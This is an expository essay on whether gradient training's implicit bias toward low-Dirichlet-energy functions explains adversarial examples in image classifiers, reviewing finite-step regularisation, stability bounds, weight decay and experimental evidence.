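# Does gradient training's preference for low-Dirichlet-energy functions explain adversarial examples?

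## What is Dirichlet energy, and how could it be linked to adversarial examples?

The Dirichlet energy of a function measures how steeply the function changes across a region. Mathematicians have long used it to study harmonic functions, and machine-learning researchers have taken it up because several lines of work suggest that ordinary training steers neural networks toward low-energy functions. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained network gets them wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) calls them a persistent failure with "mysterious origins". One proposed explanation is that training favours low-energy functions and that low energy makes the trained network easy to fool.

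### Classifiers, boundaries and attacks

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one score (a logit) for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. With two classes, a single score $f(x)$ is enough, and its sign determines the label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes, which for two classes is where $f(x)=0$. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that this set is almost surely a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space for two-class networks with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. A 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale image is a list of 784 numbers, so the boundary between two kinds of image is a 783-dimensional surface.

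MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images of that size. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, attacked MNIST classifiers, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of their attacks, projected gradient descent, changes the image in 40 steps of 0.01, each in a direction that raises the network's error, and brings any pixel that leaves the permitted range back into it. A person can still read a 3 altered within that limit, though it looks smudged, but an undefended network may well classify it as an 8.

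The limit of 0.3 applies to the largest change in any single pixel, which is called the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so for an image with 784 pixels the same attack can have a Euclidean norm as large as $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. A claim that a network is robust is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and size of the attack. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack of a stated norm and size.

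The logit margin of an input is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The robust radius is the distance from the input to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Doubling every score doubles the margin but leaves the radius unchanged, because no label changes. The margin gives a lower bound on the radius if we also know how steeply the margin can fall. For example, if the margin at an image is 2 and can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance, an attacker must move the image at least half a unit to change its label.

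### Measuring steepness

The input gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. (With several outputs it is a matrix, the Jacobian.) Training uses another derivative, the one with respect to the weights, and much of the difficulty in this subject lies in getting from one to the other. The Dirichlet energy of $f$ over a region $\Omega$ is the integral of the squared length of the input gradient:

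$$E(f)=\int_\Omega \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2\,dx .$$

Some papers put a factor of one half in front, which makes no difference to any comparison.

The simplest case already shows what low energy rules out. Let a score on a line climb from −1 to +1 at a constant rate over a stretch of width $w$. The slope is $2/w$ and its square is $4/w^2$. Multiplying by the width gives

$$E=\frac{4}{w^2}\times w=\frac{4}{w}.$$

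A transition of width 1 has energy 4, one of width 0.1 has energy 40, and one of width 0.01 has energy 400. A step of zero width would have infinite energy. These are the lowest energies possible for each width, because squaring the slope makes steep parts add more energy than gentle parts save. A function with low energy therefore changes gradually, if it changes at all.

This is a stronger requirement than simplicity in the everyday sense. Dherin, Munn and Barrett (2021), in *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning*, approached energy through arc length. They trained a network with three layers of 300 units on only ten data points, with no explicit penalty on complexity, and the learned curve ended up close to the shortest path through the points. The length of a curve is the integral of $\sqrt{1+f'(x)^2}$, which is roughly $1+\tfrac12 f'(x)^2$ for gentle slopes, so a short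 curve with gentle slopes also has low energy. The approximation fails for steep slopes. The ramp above has length $\sqrt{w^2+4}$, which shrinks toward 2 as the ramp steepens into a cliff, while its energy grows without limit. A bias toward short curves could therefore allow a cliff that a bias toward low energy would rule out.

Nobody can integrate over every possible image, so in practice researchers average over the data. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, use

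$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 ,$$

taken on the logits at the $n$ training points, and name it geometric complexity. The plainer name is data-weighted energy, as opposed to the volume-weighted energy of the integral.

The volume-weighted and data-weighted energies can be very different. For example, suppose there are two training points on a line, at x = −1 and x = 1, and the score is constant at −1 until it rises linearly to +1 across an interval of width 0.01 around zero, then stays constant. The volume-weighted energy is 400, but the data-weighted energy is zero because the function is flat at both training points. Dherin and colleagues note more generally that a network can have low geometric complexity and still be very steep where there are no data.

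Data-weighted energy counts the whole input gradient at each data point, including the part along off-data directions, meaning directions in input space along which the training data do not vary. Suppose every training point has a second coordinate of zero. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ then give the same outputs on all the data, but their data-weighted energies are 1 and 101. A learner that minimised this energy would choose the first function, which is insensitive to $x_2$.

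Real training does not always do so. *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) inserted extra pixels into images and held them at fixed values throughout training. The networks became more accurate and more fragile. Resetting the extra pixels to their training values at test time largely stopped the attacks from working, so nearly all of the fragility lay along the added directions, where the loss was steep. The paper measured the steepness of the loss, not of the logits, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for low data-weighted energy in that setting.

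### The proposal in three links

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, without an explicit penalty that favors them. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains why researchers care about it. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, yet training somehow tends to find ones that also work on new data. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to an explicit penalty on their squared norm.

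The proposal then runs as follows:

1. *Training link.* Gradient descent, helped by weight decay, arrives at functions with low energy.
2. *Boundary link.* Low energy gives the decision boundary a particular shape.
3. *Attack link.* Adversarial attacks succeed because of that shape.

The training link has the most explicit defenders. Dherin and colleagues argued in 2021 that the finite steps of gradient descent implicitly discourage steep input gradients. Their 2022 paper adds that larger learning rates, smaller batches and a penalty on the weights are all associated with lower geometric complexity. They measure the data-weighted energy at the training points. The rest of the chain involves the shape of the boundary, and arguments about that usually concern the function's behavior between data points, where the volume-weighted energy is the relevant one. Evidence about the data-weighted energy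 does not carry over to the volume-weighted energy without further argument.

The boundary link comes in two versions, and they predict nearly opposite things.

In the smoothing version, the preference for low energy blurs real differences between classes. Suppose a thin strip of class +1, of width $s$, lies between two regions of class −1. A score that is −1 at both edges of the strip and +1 in its middle has to rise by 2 and fall by 2, each within a distance of $s/2$, so its energy is at least $16/s$. For a strip of width 0.1 that is 160, whereas a function that stays at −1 throughout has zero energy. If the pressure toward low energy is strong enough, the learned boundary misses the strip because the classifier is too simple and its slopes are too gentle. An attacker then only has to push an input into the strip to cause an error.

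Barati and colleagues hold something close to this view in their 2023 paper. They study learning rules that minimise the ordinary loss plus half the Dirichlet energy. They argue that the best robust classifier may be discontinuous, in which case continuous functions, including neural networks, can approach it at most points but never uniformly. They weight the energy by volume for tractability and concede that a different weighting would be more realistic. They trained one classifier on "easy" images, one on "hard" adversarial images picked out by a detector, and one on both sets. They then compared the combined classifier with a rule that switches between the two specialists, and report that discontinuous classifiers of this kind did better on some common tasks. The procedure failed at its first step on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A pair of specialists also has more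 capacity than one network of the same size, so the discontinuity may not explain the whole advantage.

Continuity alone does not force a classifier to put its boundary in the wrong place. For any true boundary between two classes, an input can be scored by its distance from that boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score is continuous, changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, and labels every input off the boundary correctly. Continuity only prevents full confidence right up to the boundary. The smoothing explanation therefore has to rely on the energy that steep transitions add, on terms like $16/s$, so it depends on how thin the strips really are. Barati and colleagues cite evidence against their own explanation on this point. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between training images of different classes can be as much as seven times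 the size of the usual attacks, which leaves a good deal of room for a gentle transition. A network that fits all its training labels has also smoothed none of them away, so any smoothing would have to affect differences that the training set did not determine.

In the spike version, the network fits every label with little energy. Dherin and colleagues suggest that trained networks lean toward harmonic functions, which have the least energy for given boundary values, "with the dataset acting as the boundary condition". But a dataset is a set of isolated points, and in two or more dimensions a function can reach the required value at each point with a spike so narrow that it adds almost no energy. Each training image might then have a tiny robust radius, with the correct label assigned only in a small region around it. Weighting the energy by the data would not prevent this either, because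 a spike with a flat top has no slope at the training point.

The spike picture reverses an early explanation of adversarial examples. According to the summary in *An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks* (Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati, 2022), Szegedy and colleagues thought of small pockets of error in a domain that the network otherwise gets right. With spikes, the correct answers are in the pockets instead. The obvious objection is that good networks also classify new images well, even though new images would mostly fall outside these pockets. The conclusion about spikes follows from taking literally the remark by Dherin and colleagues about harmonic functions, but they do not draw it themselves.

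Most of the large literature on the link between Dirichlet energy and adversarial attacks seems to count against the proposal, because it suggests that low energy should protect a network. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) treats Dirichlet energy as a measure of vulnerability, since for small attacks of size $\delta$, the expected squared change in a network's output is about $\delta^2$ times the energy. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports a one-to-one empirical relation between the average gradient norm and vulnerability to attack.

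Both results concern averages, but an attacker looks for the worst case. *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing* (Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti) ties worst-case sensitivity to the largest gradient anywhere in the domain, which can be very large even when the average is small. For the proposal to hold, the learned function must either have such a gradient despite a small average, or have a decision boundary in the wrong place despite small gradients.

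Barati and colleagues, the researchers closest to the proposal, concluded in 2022 that a binary classifier with minimal Dirichlet energy is robust, but a year later they presented energy-penalised classifiers as unable to match the ideal one. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the 2022 paper defines a robust learning rule as one whose output hardly changes anywhere once the training set is large enough. A learner can be perfectly stable under new data in this sense and still settle on a function whose robust radius is small at many inputs.

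No published paper appears to argue all three links together. The 2023 paper by Barati and colleagues comes closest, but the researchers add its energy penalty by hand rather than deriving it from gradient descent. Other work connects training directly to fragility, without using energy. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that in certain settings gradient descent with infinitely small steps ends at networks that small perturbations can fool, even though robust networks that fit the same data exist. They trace this to a bias toward large margins relative to the size of the weights. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) adds that the outcome depends on the architecture. On data where training an ordinary ReLU network gives a fragile classifier, a modified activation function gives a robust one. *Frequency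 maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023) connects training's biases to adversarial attacks through the image frequencies that networks rely on and attacks disturb. Whether any of these biases is the same as the low-energy bias depends on how each step of gradient descent changes the input gradient.

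## Why would the steps of gradient descent favour low-energy functions?

Gradient descent changes a network's weights to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. This procedure doesn't use the input gradient, so any tendency to keep that gradient small must be a side effect. Dherin and colleagues attribute this tendency to the finite size of the steps. Ma and Ying (2021) argue in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* that it arises because finite steps can settle only where the loss is fairly flat.

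### The penalty hidden in a finite step

Let $\theta$ be the weights, $L(\theta)$ the loss and $h$ the learning rate. One step of gradient descent replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-h\nabla_\theta L$. With infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a smooth downhill path called gradient flow. Real steps leave that path because each one uses the gradient at its starting point for its whole length. In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived a smooth path that the real steps follow more closely.

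The calculation compares two expansions. Gradient flow that runs for a time $h$ moves the weights to

$$\theta-h\nabla_\theta L+\frac{h^2}{2}H\nabla_\theta L+\dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A gradient descent step has no $h^2$ term. To cancel that term, the flow has to run on a slightly different loss, whose gradient is larger by $\tfrac{h}{2}H\nabla_\theta L$. Since $H\nabla_\theta L$ is half the gradient of $\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$, the modified loss is

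$$\tilde L=L+\frac{h}{4}\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2 .$$

For example, with a single weight $w$, loss $w^2/2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a gradient descent step multiplies $w$ by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by about 0.9048, and flow on the modified loss multiplies it by about 0.9003.

Gradient descent therefore behaves roughly as if the loss included a penalty on its steep regions, an effect Barrett and Dherin call implicit gradient regularisation. The penalty grows with the learning rate, but the approximation becomes inaccurate when the rate is too large.

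To see what the penalty means for the network itself, take one output $f$ and the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ on one example with correct answer $y$. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta L=(f-y)\nabla_\theta f$, so the penalty is

$$\frac{h}{4}\,(f-y)^2\,\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2 .$$

The factor $f-y$ is the residual. Dherin and colleagues show that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same structure, with the predicted probability minus the correct one as the residual. The steps of gradient descent therefore discourage large weight gradients in proportion to the squared residual, so the pressure weakens as the network fits the example better. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5, the squared residual for that class is 0.25. At a probability of 0.99 it is 0.0001, so the pressure is 2,500 times weaker, and at a perfect fit the pressure is zero.

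Barrett and Dherin acknowledge that the modified loss has the same global minima as the original, so the penalty cannot make one perfect fit preferable to another. They argue that it matters because it changes the path training takes, and in a network with many perfect fits a different path may well end at a different one. Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, object that the approximation holds only for a finite time and so cannot explain which minima training favours in the long run. This seems to us a valid limit on the theory, though the penalty could still have most of its effect early in training, while the residuals are large.

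Most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step computes the loss on a small batch of examples. The squared gradient of a batch's average loss includes products between the gradients of different examples. If two examples have large but opposite gradients, the average is zero and so is the penalty, however steep the network is in its weights. The argument by Dherin and colleagues therefore also requires these products, and similar ones between different outputs, to be small or positive. The penalty on individual weight gradients is then proportional to $h/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Experiments can test whether larger learning rates and smaller batches lower the energy, as they should if smaller weight gradients bring smaller input gradients with them.

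The steps of gradient descent need not favour low-energy functions. Barrett and Dherin tested their theory on the model $f(x)=abx$, with two weights $a$ and $b$ and a single training example. If that example has $x=y=1$, every perfect fit satisfies $ab=1$. The squared norm of the model's gradient with respect to its weights is then $a^2+b^2$, which equals 2 when both weights are 1 and 100.01 when they are 10 and 0.1. Larger learning rates led to fits with smaller $a^2+b^2$, as the theory predicts. But all these fits are the same function, $f(x)=x$, so reducing $a^2+b^2$ among them doesn't lower the energy.

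### From weight gradients to input gradients

The link between the two gradients comes from the way a network multiplies its input by weights. Consider the first layer, which computes $z=Wx+b$ and passes $z$ on to the rest of the network. Let $v$ be the derivative of the output with respect to $z$. The chain rule gives three gradients:

$$\nabla_x f=W^{\top}v,\qquad \nabla_W f=v\,x^{\top},\qquad \nabla_b f=v .$$

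All three contain $v$. The squared lengths of the last two add up to $\|v\|^2(1+\|x\|^2)$. The first has length at most $\|W\|\,\|v\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Eliminating $v$ gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|^2}{1+\|x\|^2}\Big(\|\nabla_W f\|^2+\|\nabla_b f\|^2\Big).$$

Intuitively, a small change to the input $x$ has the same effect on $z$ as a suitable small change to $W$. A network that is very sensitive to its input must therefore also be sensitive to its weights, unless $W$ is large or $x$ is small.

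Dherin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to every layer. For layer $i$, the output $u_{i-1}(x)$ of the previous layer takes the place of $x$, and the derivative of that output with respect to the original input enters as an extra factor. Adding up the $l$ layers gives

$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2\sum_{i=1}^{l}\frac{1+\|u_{i-1}(x)\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2\,\|\nabla_x u_{i-1}(x)\|^2}\;\le\;\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2 .$$

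For the first layer, $u_0(x)$ is $x$ itself, so its derivative has norm 1. Every layer adds a positive term to the sum, so the authors suggest that deeper networks may be pushed more strongly toward low energy.

The inequality is a theorem, but it becomes less useful as that sum shrinks. The terms of the sum shrink as the weight matrices grow, and small weight gradients then permit larger input gradients. In their 2021 paper, Dherin and colleagues expect the pressure on weight gradients to carry over to input gradients mainly at the beginning of training, when the layer norms are small, since the norms tend to grow afterwards. Their 2022 paper gives a more general requirement that the sum shrink more slowly than the squared weight gradient.

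Ma and Ying measured how much the first layer grows in one case, a fully connected network they trained on FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The norm of the first weight matrix rose as follows.

| Training steps | Norm of first-layer weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.032 |
| 1,000 | 1.218 |
| 10,000 | 2.011 |
| 20,000 | 2.257 |
| 50,000 | 2.270 |

The first-layer bound depends on the square of the norm, so it loosened nearly fivefold over training and then stopped loosening. The residuals shrank as the bound loosened, so both factors that the finite-step argument relies on get worse as the network fits its data.

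### Minima that finite steps can hold

Ma and Ying's argument applies at a perfect fit, where the finite-step argument no longer does. Suppose the loss near a minimum is a parabola with curvature $\lambda$. Each step with learning rate $h$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-h\lambda$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves at every step. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, so the weights jump across the minimum and land further away each time. Gradient descent can stay at the minimum only if $\lambda\le 2/h$, so a large learning rate rules out sharp minima.

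At a perfect fit, and for the squared loss, curvature has a simple relation to weight gradients. The sum of the curvatures in all directions (the trace of $H$) equals the average of $\|\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\|^2$ over the training points. No residual appears in it. Combining this with the first-layer inequality, and dropping the bias term, Ma and Ying obtain

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{Tr}(H).$$

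The left side is the data-weighted energy. A flat minimum therefore has limited energy, as long as the first-layer weights are not too large and no training input is too close to zero.

The strength of the limit depends on what stability implies about the trace. Ma and Ying's bound is $2p/h$, where $p$ is the number of weights. Their FashionMNIST network has about 0.9 million, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the bound is about 18 million, which excludes very little. Wu and Su improved the bound to $2/h$ for SGD with a batch size of one, whatever the size of the network, which gives 20 at the same learning rate. Stability limits the trace much less for full-batch gradient descent, because only the largest curvature has to stay below $2/h$, and the trace can be as large as $2n/h$ for $n$ training examples.

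Together, the two papers' results imply that the energy at a stable perfect fit is at most $2\|W_1\|^2/(h\min_i\|x_i\|^2)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the final first-layer norm of 2.27 and an assumed smallest input norm of 10, this limit is about 1. A score that changes by 2 between two images 10 units apart needs an average slope of 0.2, which is 0.04 when squared. On these numbers, stability would rule out very steep functions at the training points but would still allow about 25 times the energy of that gentle slope.

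Ma and Ying also extend their bound on the input gradient to small balls around the training points, assuming that the weight gradient does not grow too quickly when the weights change slightly. This is a partial step from data-weighted energy toward volume-weighted energy, but the bound does not apply outside the balls. They interpret the result as a guarantee of robustness near the training data, which is the opposite of what the proposal about adversarial examples requires.

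Wu and Su's experiments support the stability limit in simple models. They trained linear predictors of the form $f(x)=\sum_j a_jb_jx_j$ with 1,000 inputs and 300 examples. As they varied the learning rate, the trace at the minima that SGD found stayed close to $2/h$, while the trace for full-batch gradient descent barely changed. In a two-layer network, the trace kept falling throughout training, and they point out that stability alone cannot explain this.

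In the same linear model, the flattest fit can differ from the fit with the lowest energy. For the kind of data Wu and Su study, the trace at the flattest parameter setting for a given function is about twice the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients $a_jb_j$, while the energy is the sum of their squares. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a smaller sum of absolute values than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), 1 against 1.6, but a larger energy, 1 against 0.64. If both fitted the data, a preference for flatness would favour the function with more energy.

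The stability condition is less reliable in practical networks. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that large-scale training often crosses the classical boundary without becoming unstable, and that for SGD the relevant curvature is an average over batches. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, cause a different problem. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) points out that in networks with these layers, sharpness scales inversely with the squared norm of the weights. Training can then reach a flatter minimum by enlarging weights whose scale the normalisation cancels, without changing the function or its energy. Ma and Ying's inequality still holds, because $\|W_1\|^2$ grows as the trace falls, but its limit on the energy gets no tighter.

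### What happens to energy in experiments

In the ten-point fit, the learned curve ended up close to the shortest path through the data. This is the most intuitive of the experiments and probably the weakest. In the 2022 version, Dherin and colleagues trained a network on ten evenly spaced points from the parabola $y=x^2$ between −1 and 1, using full-batch gradient descent for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.02, with five random starts. The learned function began close to zero everywhere and became more complex only gradually.

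This experiment is limited evidence about the steps, for two reasons. First, straight lines between the ten points have an energy of about 2.63, the lowest possible for any function through them, and the parabola itself has 2.67. Because these values are so close, the experiment shows that the network avoids wild oscillation but can hardly distinguish a preference for low energy from a preference for some other kind of smooth curve. Second, the starting point may explain much of the low energy. Dherin and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks begin near the zero function, with energy closer to zero the more layers they have. A network that starts flat and bends only as far as the data require will end with low energy even if the size of its steps has no influence.

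Experiments that vary the step size are more informative. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With a batch size of 512, they tried five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, for 30,000 steps each. They then fixed the learning rate at 0.2 and tried eight batch sizes from 8 to 1,024, for 100,000 steps each. They ran every setting from three random starts. All the networks reached zero training loss. Both predictions held, and test accuracy was higher where energy was lower. The paper plots the energies but doesn't tabulate them, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

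Because the number of steps was fixed, the highest learning rate in the first comparison corresponds to 40 times as much gradient-flow time as the lowest. The extra time probably raised the energy, which would work against the result, since energy grew during training in the ten-point fit. In the batch-size comparison, the learning rate and the number of steps were both constant, so gradient-flow time did not vary.

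The effect also appeared in fully connected networks on MNIST, and in ResNet-18 trained with a decaying learning rate, flipped copies of the images and a penalty on the weights together, though the curves were noisier. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports it for ResNet-18 with momentum, a common variant of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one.

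None of this establishes which mechanism is responsible, because the finite-step penalty and the stability argument both predict lower energy at larger learning rates and smaller batches. Dherin and colleagues came closer with an experiment that kept the learning rate at 0.02 and added the squared loss gradient to the loss as an explicit penalty, with strengths from 0.005 to 0.05. Finite steps at that learning rate already supply a penalty of strength $0.02/4=0.005$, so the smallest explicit penalty doubled the total. Energy decreased as the explicit penalty increased. This seems to us the best evidence that penalizing weight gradients also reduces input gradients in a realistic network, which the inequality alone could not show.

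They also deliberately mislabelled up to 25% of the training images, and energy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. This fits the finite-step account, in which wrong labels keep the residuals large and so maintain the pressure towards low energy, but it is surprising if one expects noisy labels to force a more contorted function. However, they measured energy at the moment of highest test accuracy, which may well have come before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, so the finding may not apply to a network that fits them all.

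Ma and Ying tested the link between the two gradients by training fully connected networks on 5,000 FashionMNIST images from five classes, and a VGG-11-type convolutional network on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They trained each network five times for each combination of learning rate and batch size, for 100,000 steps per run. They then plotted each trained network's root-mean-square weight gradient against its root-mean-square input gradient. The two rose and fell together, and both were low with large learning rates and small batches. A residual network trained on part of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, showed a similar pattern. They describe the correlations as strong but report no coefficients. Larger weights tend to raise both gradients, so some of the correlation may reflect the overall size of the weights.

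Network width also affects energy. As a network gets wider, its error on new data often falls, rises around the width at which it can just fit its training set, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from 1 to 128 (the standard width is 64) and found that energy followed the same pattern. Beyond the width at which energy peaked, wider networks had lower energy. This would be expected if training favours low-energy fits when several are available, since a wider network has more possible fits. The evidence is indirect, though, because networks of different widths differ in much besides the number of available fits.

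### Adam and larger models

Most of these experiments used plain SGD, whereas much of modern training uses Adam, a method that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. The change matters a great deal for the finite-step argument. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, repeated the analysis for Adam and found that the correction to the loss, for most of training, is approximately

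$$\frac h2\left(\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}-\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\|\nabla_\theta L\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values, $\beta$ controls how long Adam averages the gradients and $\rho$ how long it averages their squares. At the common settings of 0.9 and 0.999, the bracket is 19 − 1,999 = −1,980. The sign is negative, so the correction hinders the reduction of the loss gradient. With momentum alone the sign stays positive, and *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives the amplification over plain SGD as $(1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 19 at the same setting.

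Cattaneo and colleagues trained residual networks, simple convolutional networks and Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam. The networks generalised worse where the theory predicted a stronger reversed effect. The experiments did not measure energy, but if the finite-step penalty were the main cause of low energy, larger learning rates should raise energy under Adam.

Dherin and colleagues found otherwise. When they trained ResNet-18 with Adam at the same settings of $\beta$ and $\rho$, larger learning rates still lowered the energy for most of training, while the effect of batch size became unclear. So either the noise from their batches of 512 changes the picture, or the learning rate lowers energy by some route other than the finite-step penalty, perhaps through stability. The graph-network paper likewise found that the regularising effect it had derived for SGD seemed to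 persist under Adam, and it describes the theory for mini-batch Adam as open. (The main theorem of Cattaneo and colleagues does cover mini-batches, but they interpret the correction as regularisation only for full batches.)

A more recent result casts doubt on whether Adam has the kind of fixed preference the proposal needs. *Watch Your Step* (2026) proves that under some learning-rate schedules no single function of the weights, including any squared norm, can describe what Adam favours on every training run. The solution depends on the path that training took. Low energy could still be the typical outcome, but a general theorem is less likely. Dherin and colleagues list as a limitation that they tested only fully connected and residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR. Applying their findings to large transformers trained with Adam is an extrapolation, and the sign change in the theory is a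 good reason to be cautious about it.

### A limit on energy is not a preference for the minimum

Linear models show how far the theory is from proving that gradient descent minimises energy. For $f(x)=w\cdot x$ the energy is $\|w\|^2$, so Dherin and colleagues remark in 2021 that their argument recovers the known tendency of SGD to find linear models with small weights. We doubt that it does, because the weight gradient of a linear model is $x$, which does not depend on $w$, so the finite-step penalty can reduce only the residual. The tendency arises instead because every step adds some multiple of the training inputs to $w$. With the squared loss, training therefore ends at the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, whatever the learning rate. If the weights start at zero, that is also the fit with the smallest norm.

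If the weights start elsewhere, the function that training finds need not have low energy. The functions $x_1$ and $x_1+10x_2$ from the earlier example both perfectly fit training points at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with correct outputs 1 and −1. The gradient with respect to the second weight is zero at both points, so training that starts with $w=(0,10)$ ends at the second function, which has far more energy. Stability does not favour the low-energy function either, because the trace of $H$ is 1 at both solutions, so they are equally flat. Ma and Ying's inequality still holds, since $\|W_1\|^2$ is 101 at the second solution, but it does not make training less likely to end there.

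Deeper networks behave the same way. The first-layer gradient $v\,x^{\top}$ is zero along any direction in which every training input has zero component, so gradient descent leaves the first-layer weights along that direction at their random starting values, whatever the step size. Removing the energy these weights contribute requires something that acts on the weights directly, such as weight decay.

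## What do weight decay and margin maximisation minimise?

Weight decay shrinks every weight, including those the training data don't affect. For a linear model, the energy is the squared weight norm $\|w\|^2$, so weight decay penalises energy. In the earlier example, gradient descent left the second weight at its starting value of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, weight decay multiplies that weight by 0.99995 at each step, so it falls from 10 to 1 in about 46,000 steps, and the energy falls from 101 to about 2.

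With a second layer, the squared weight norm and the energy differ. The model $f(x)=abx$ has energy $(ab)^2$ and squared weight norm $a^2+b^2$, which is at least $2|ab|$. The smallest weights still give the smallest energy, because this minimum norm and the energy both rise with $|ab|$. With several outputs, the smallest weights can give a larger energy than necessary. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) reports that the smallest squared norm with which $L$ fully connected linear layers can represent a matrix $A$ is $L\sum_k s_k^{2/L}$, where the singular values $s_k$ are the factors by which $A$ stretches its principal directions. The energy is $\sum_k s_k^2$. With two layers, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0 has a squared norm of 2 and an energy of 1, while one with singular values 0.6 and 0.6 has a squared norm of 2.4 and an energy of 0.72. If both fitted the data,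 weight decay would favour the first matrix, which has more energy.

### Deep networks: a ceiling on the input gradient

Most of the relevant theory concerns ReLU networks, whose hidden units pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. At a given input, the gradient of such a network with $L$ layers and one output is a product of its weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. The length of a product is at most the product of the matrices' norms. Combining this with the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means gives

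$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|\le\left(\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{L}\right)^{L/2},$$

which is the one-output case of a bound that Jacot proves. For three layers with a squared weight norm of 12, the ceiling is 8. Halving the squared norm lowers it to about 2.8. The ceiling applies at every input, so it limits the volume-weighted energy and even the steepest slope anywhere. The finite-step and stability arguments do neither.

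In practice the ceiling is far too high to be informative, and lowering it need not lower the gradient. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained the 50-layer image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The product of its layers' norms exceeded the largest input gradient they measured on the images by about 40 orders of magnitude.

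Normalisation layers weaken the argument further, because they cancel the scale of the weights before them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that weight decay then places no real limit on the function. Yet it still raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network trained with SGD on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. They attribute the benefit to a higher effective learning rate. When only the direction of a layer's weights matters, this rate is roughly the nominal rate divided by the squared norm of those weights, so smaller weights turn further at each step. Without decay, the effective rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). To test this explanation, they trained a network without decay but rescaled its weights after each epoch to match the norms of a network with decay. This closed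 almost all of the accuracy gap.

Weight decay may therefore lower energy in these networks by increasing the effective step size, as described in the previous section. Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10 with eight decay coefficients from 0 to 0.0025 and found that the largest input gradient on the training images fell, with some noise, as the coefficient rose. This result supports the claim that weight decay reduces steepness, but because ResNet20 contains normalisation layers, it does not establish that smaller weights are the direct cause.

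Zhang and colleagues did find a setting in which weight decay penalises energy itself. They used K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. With one version of K-FAC, they show that weight decay on a linear network is equivalent to a penalty on the squared input gradient. In their experiments, this combination also reduced input gradients in nonlinear classifiers. However, few people train large networks this way.

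### Two-layer networks: the total change of slope

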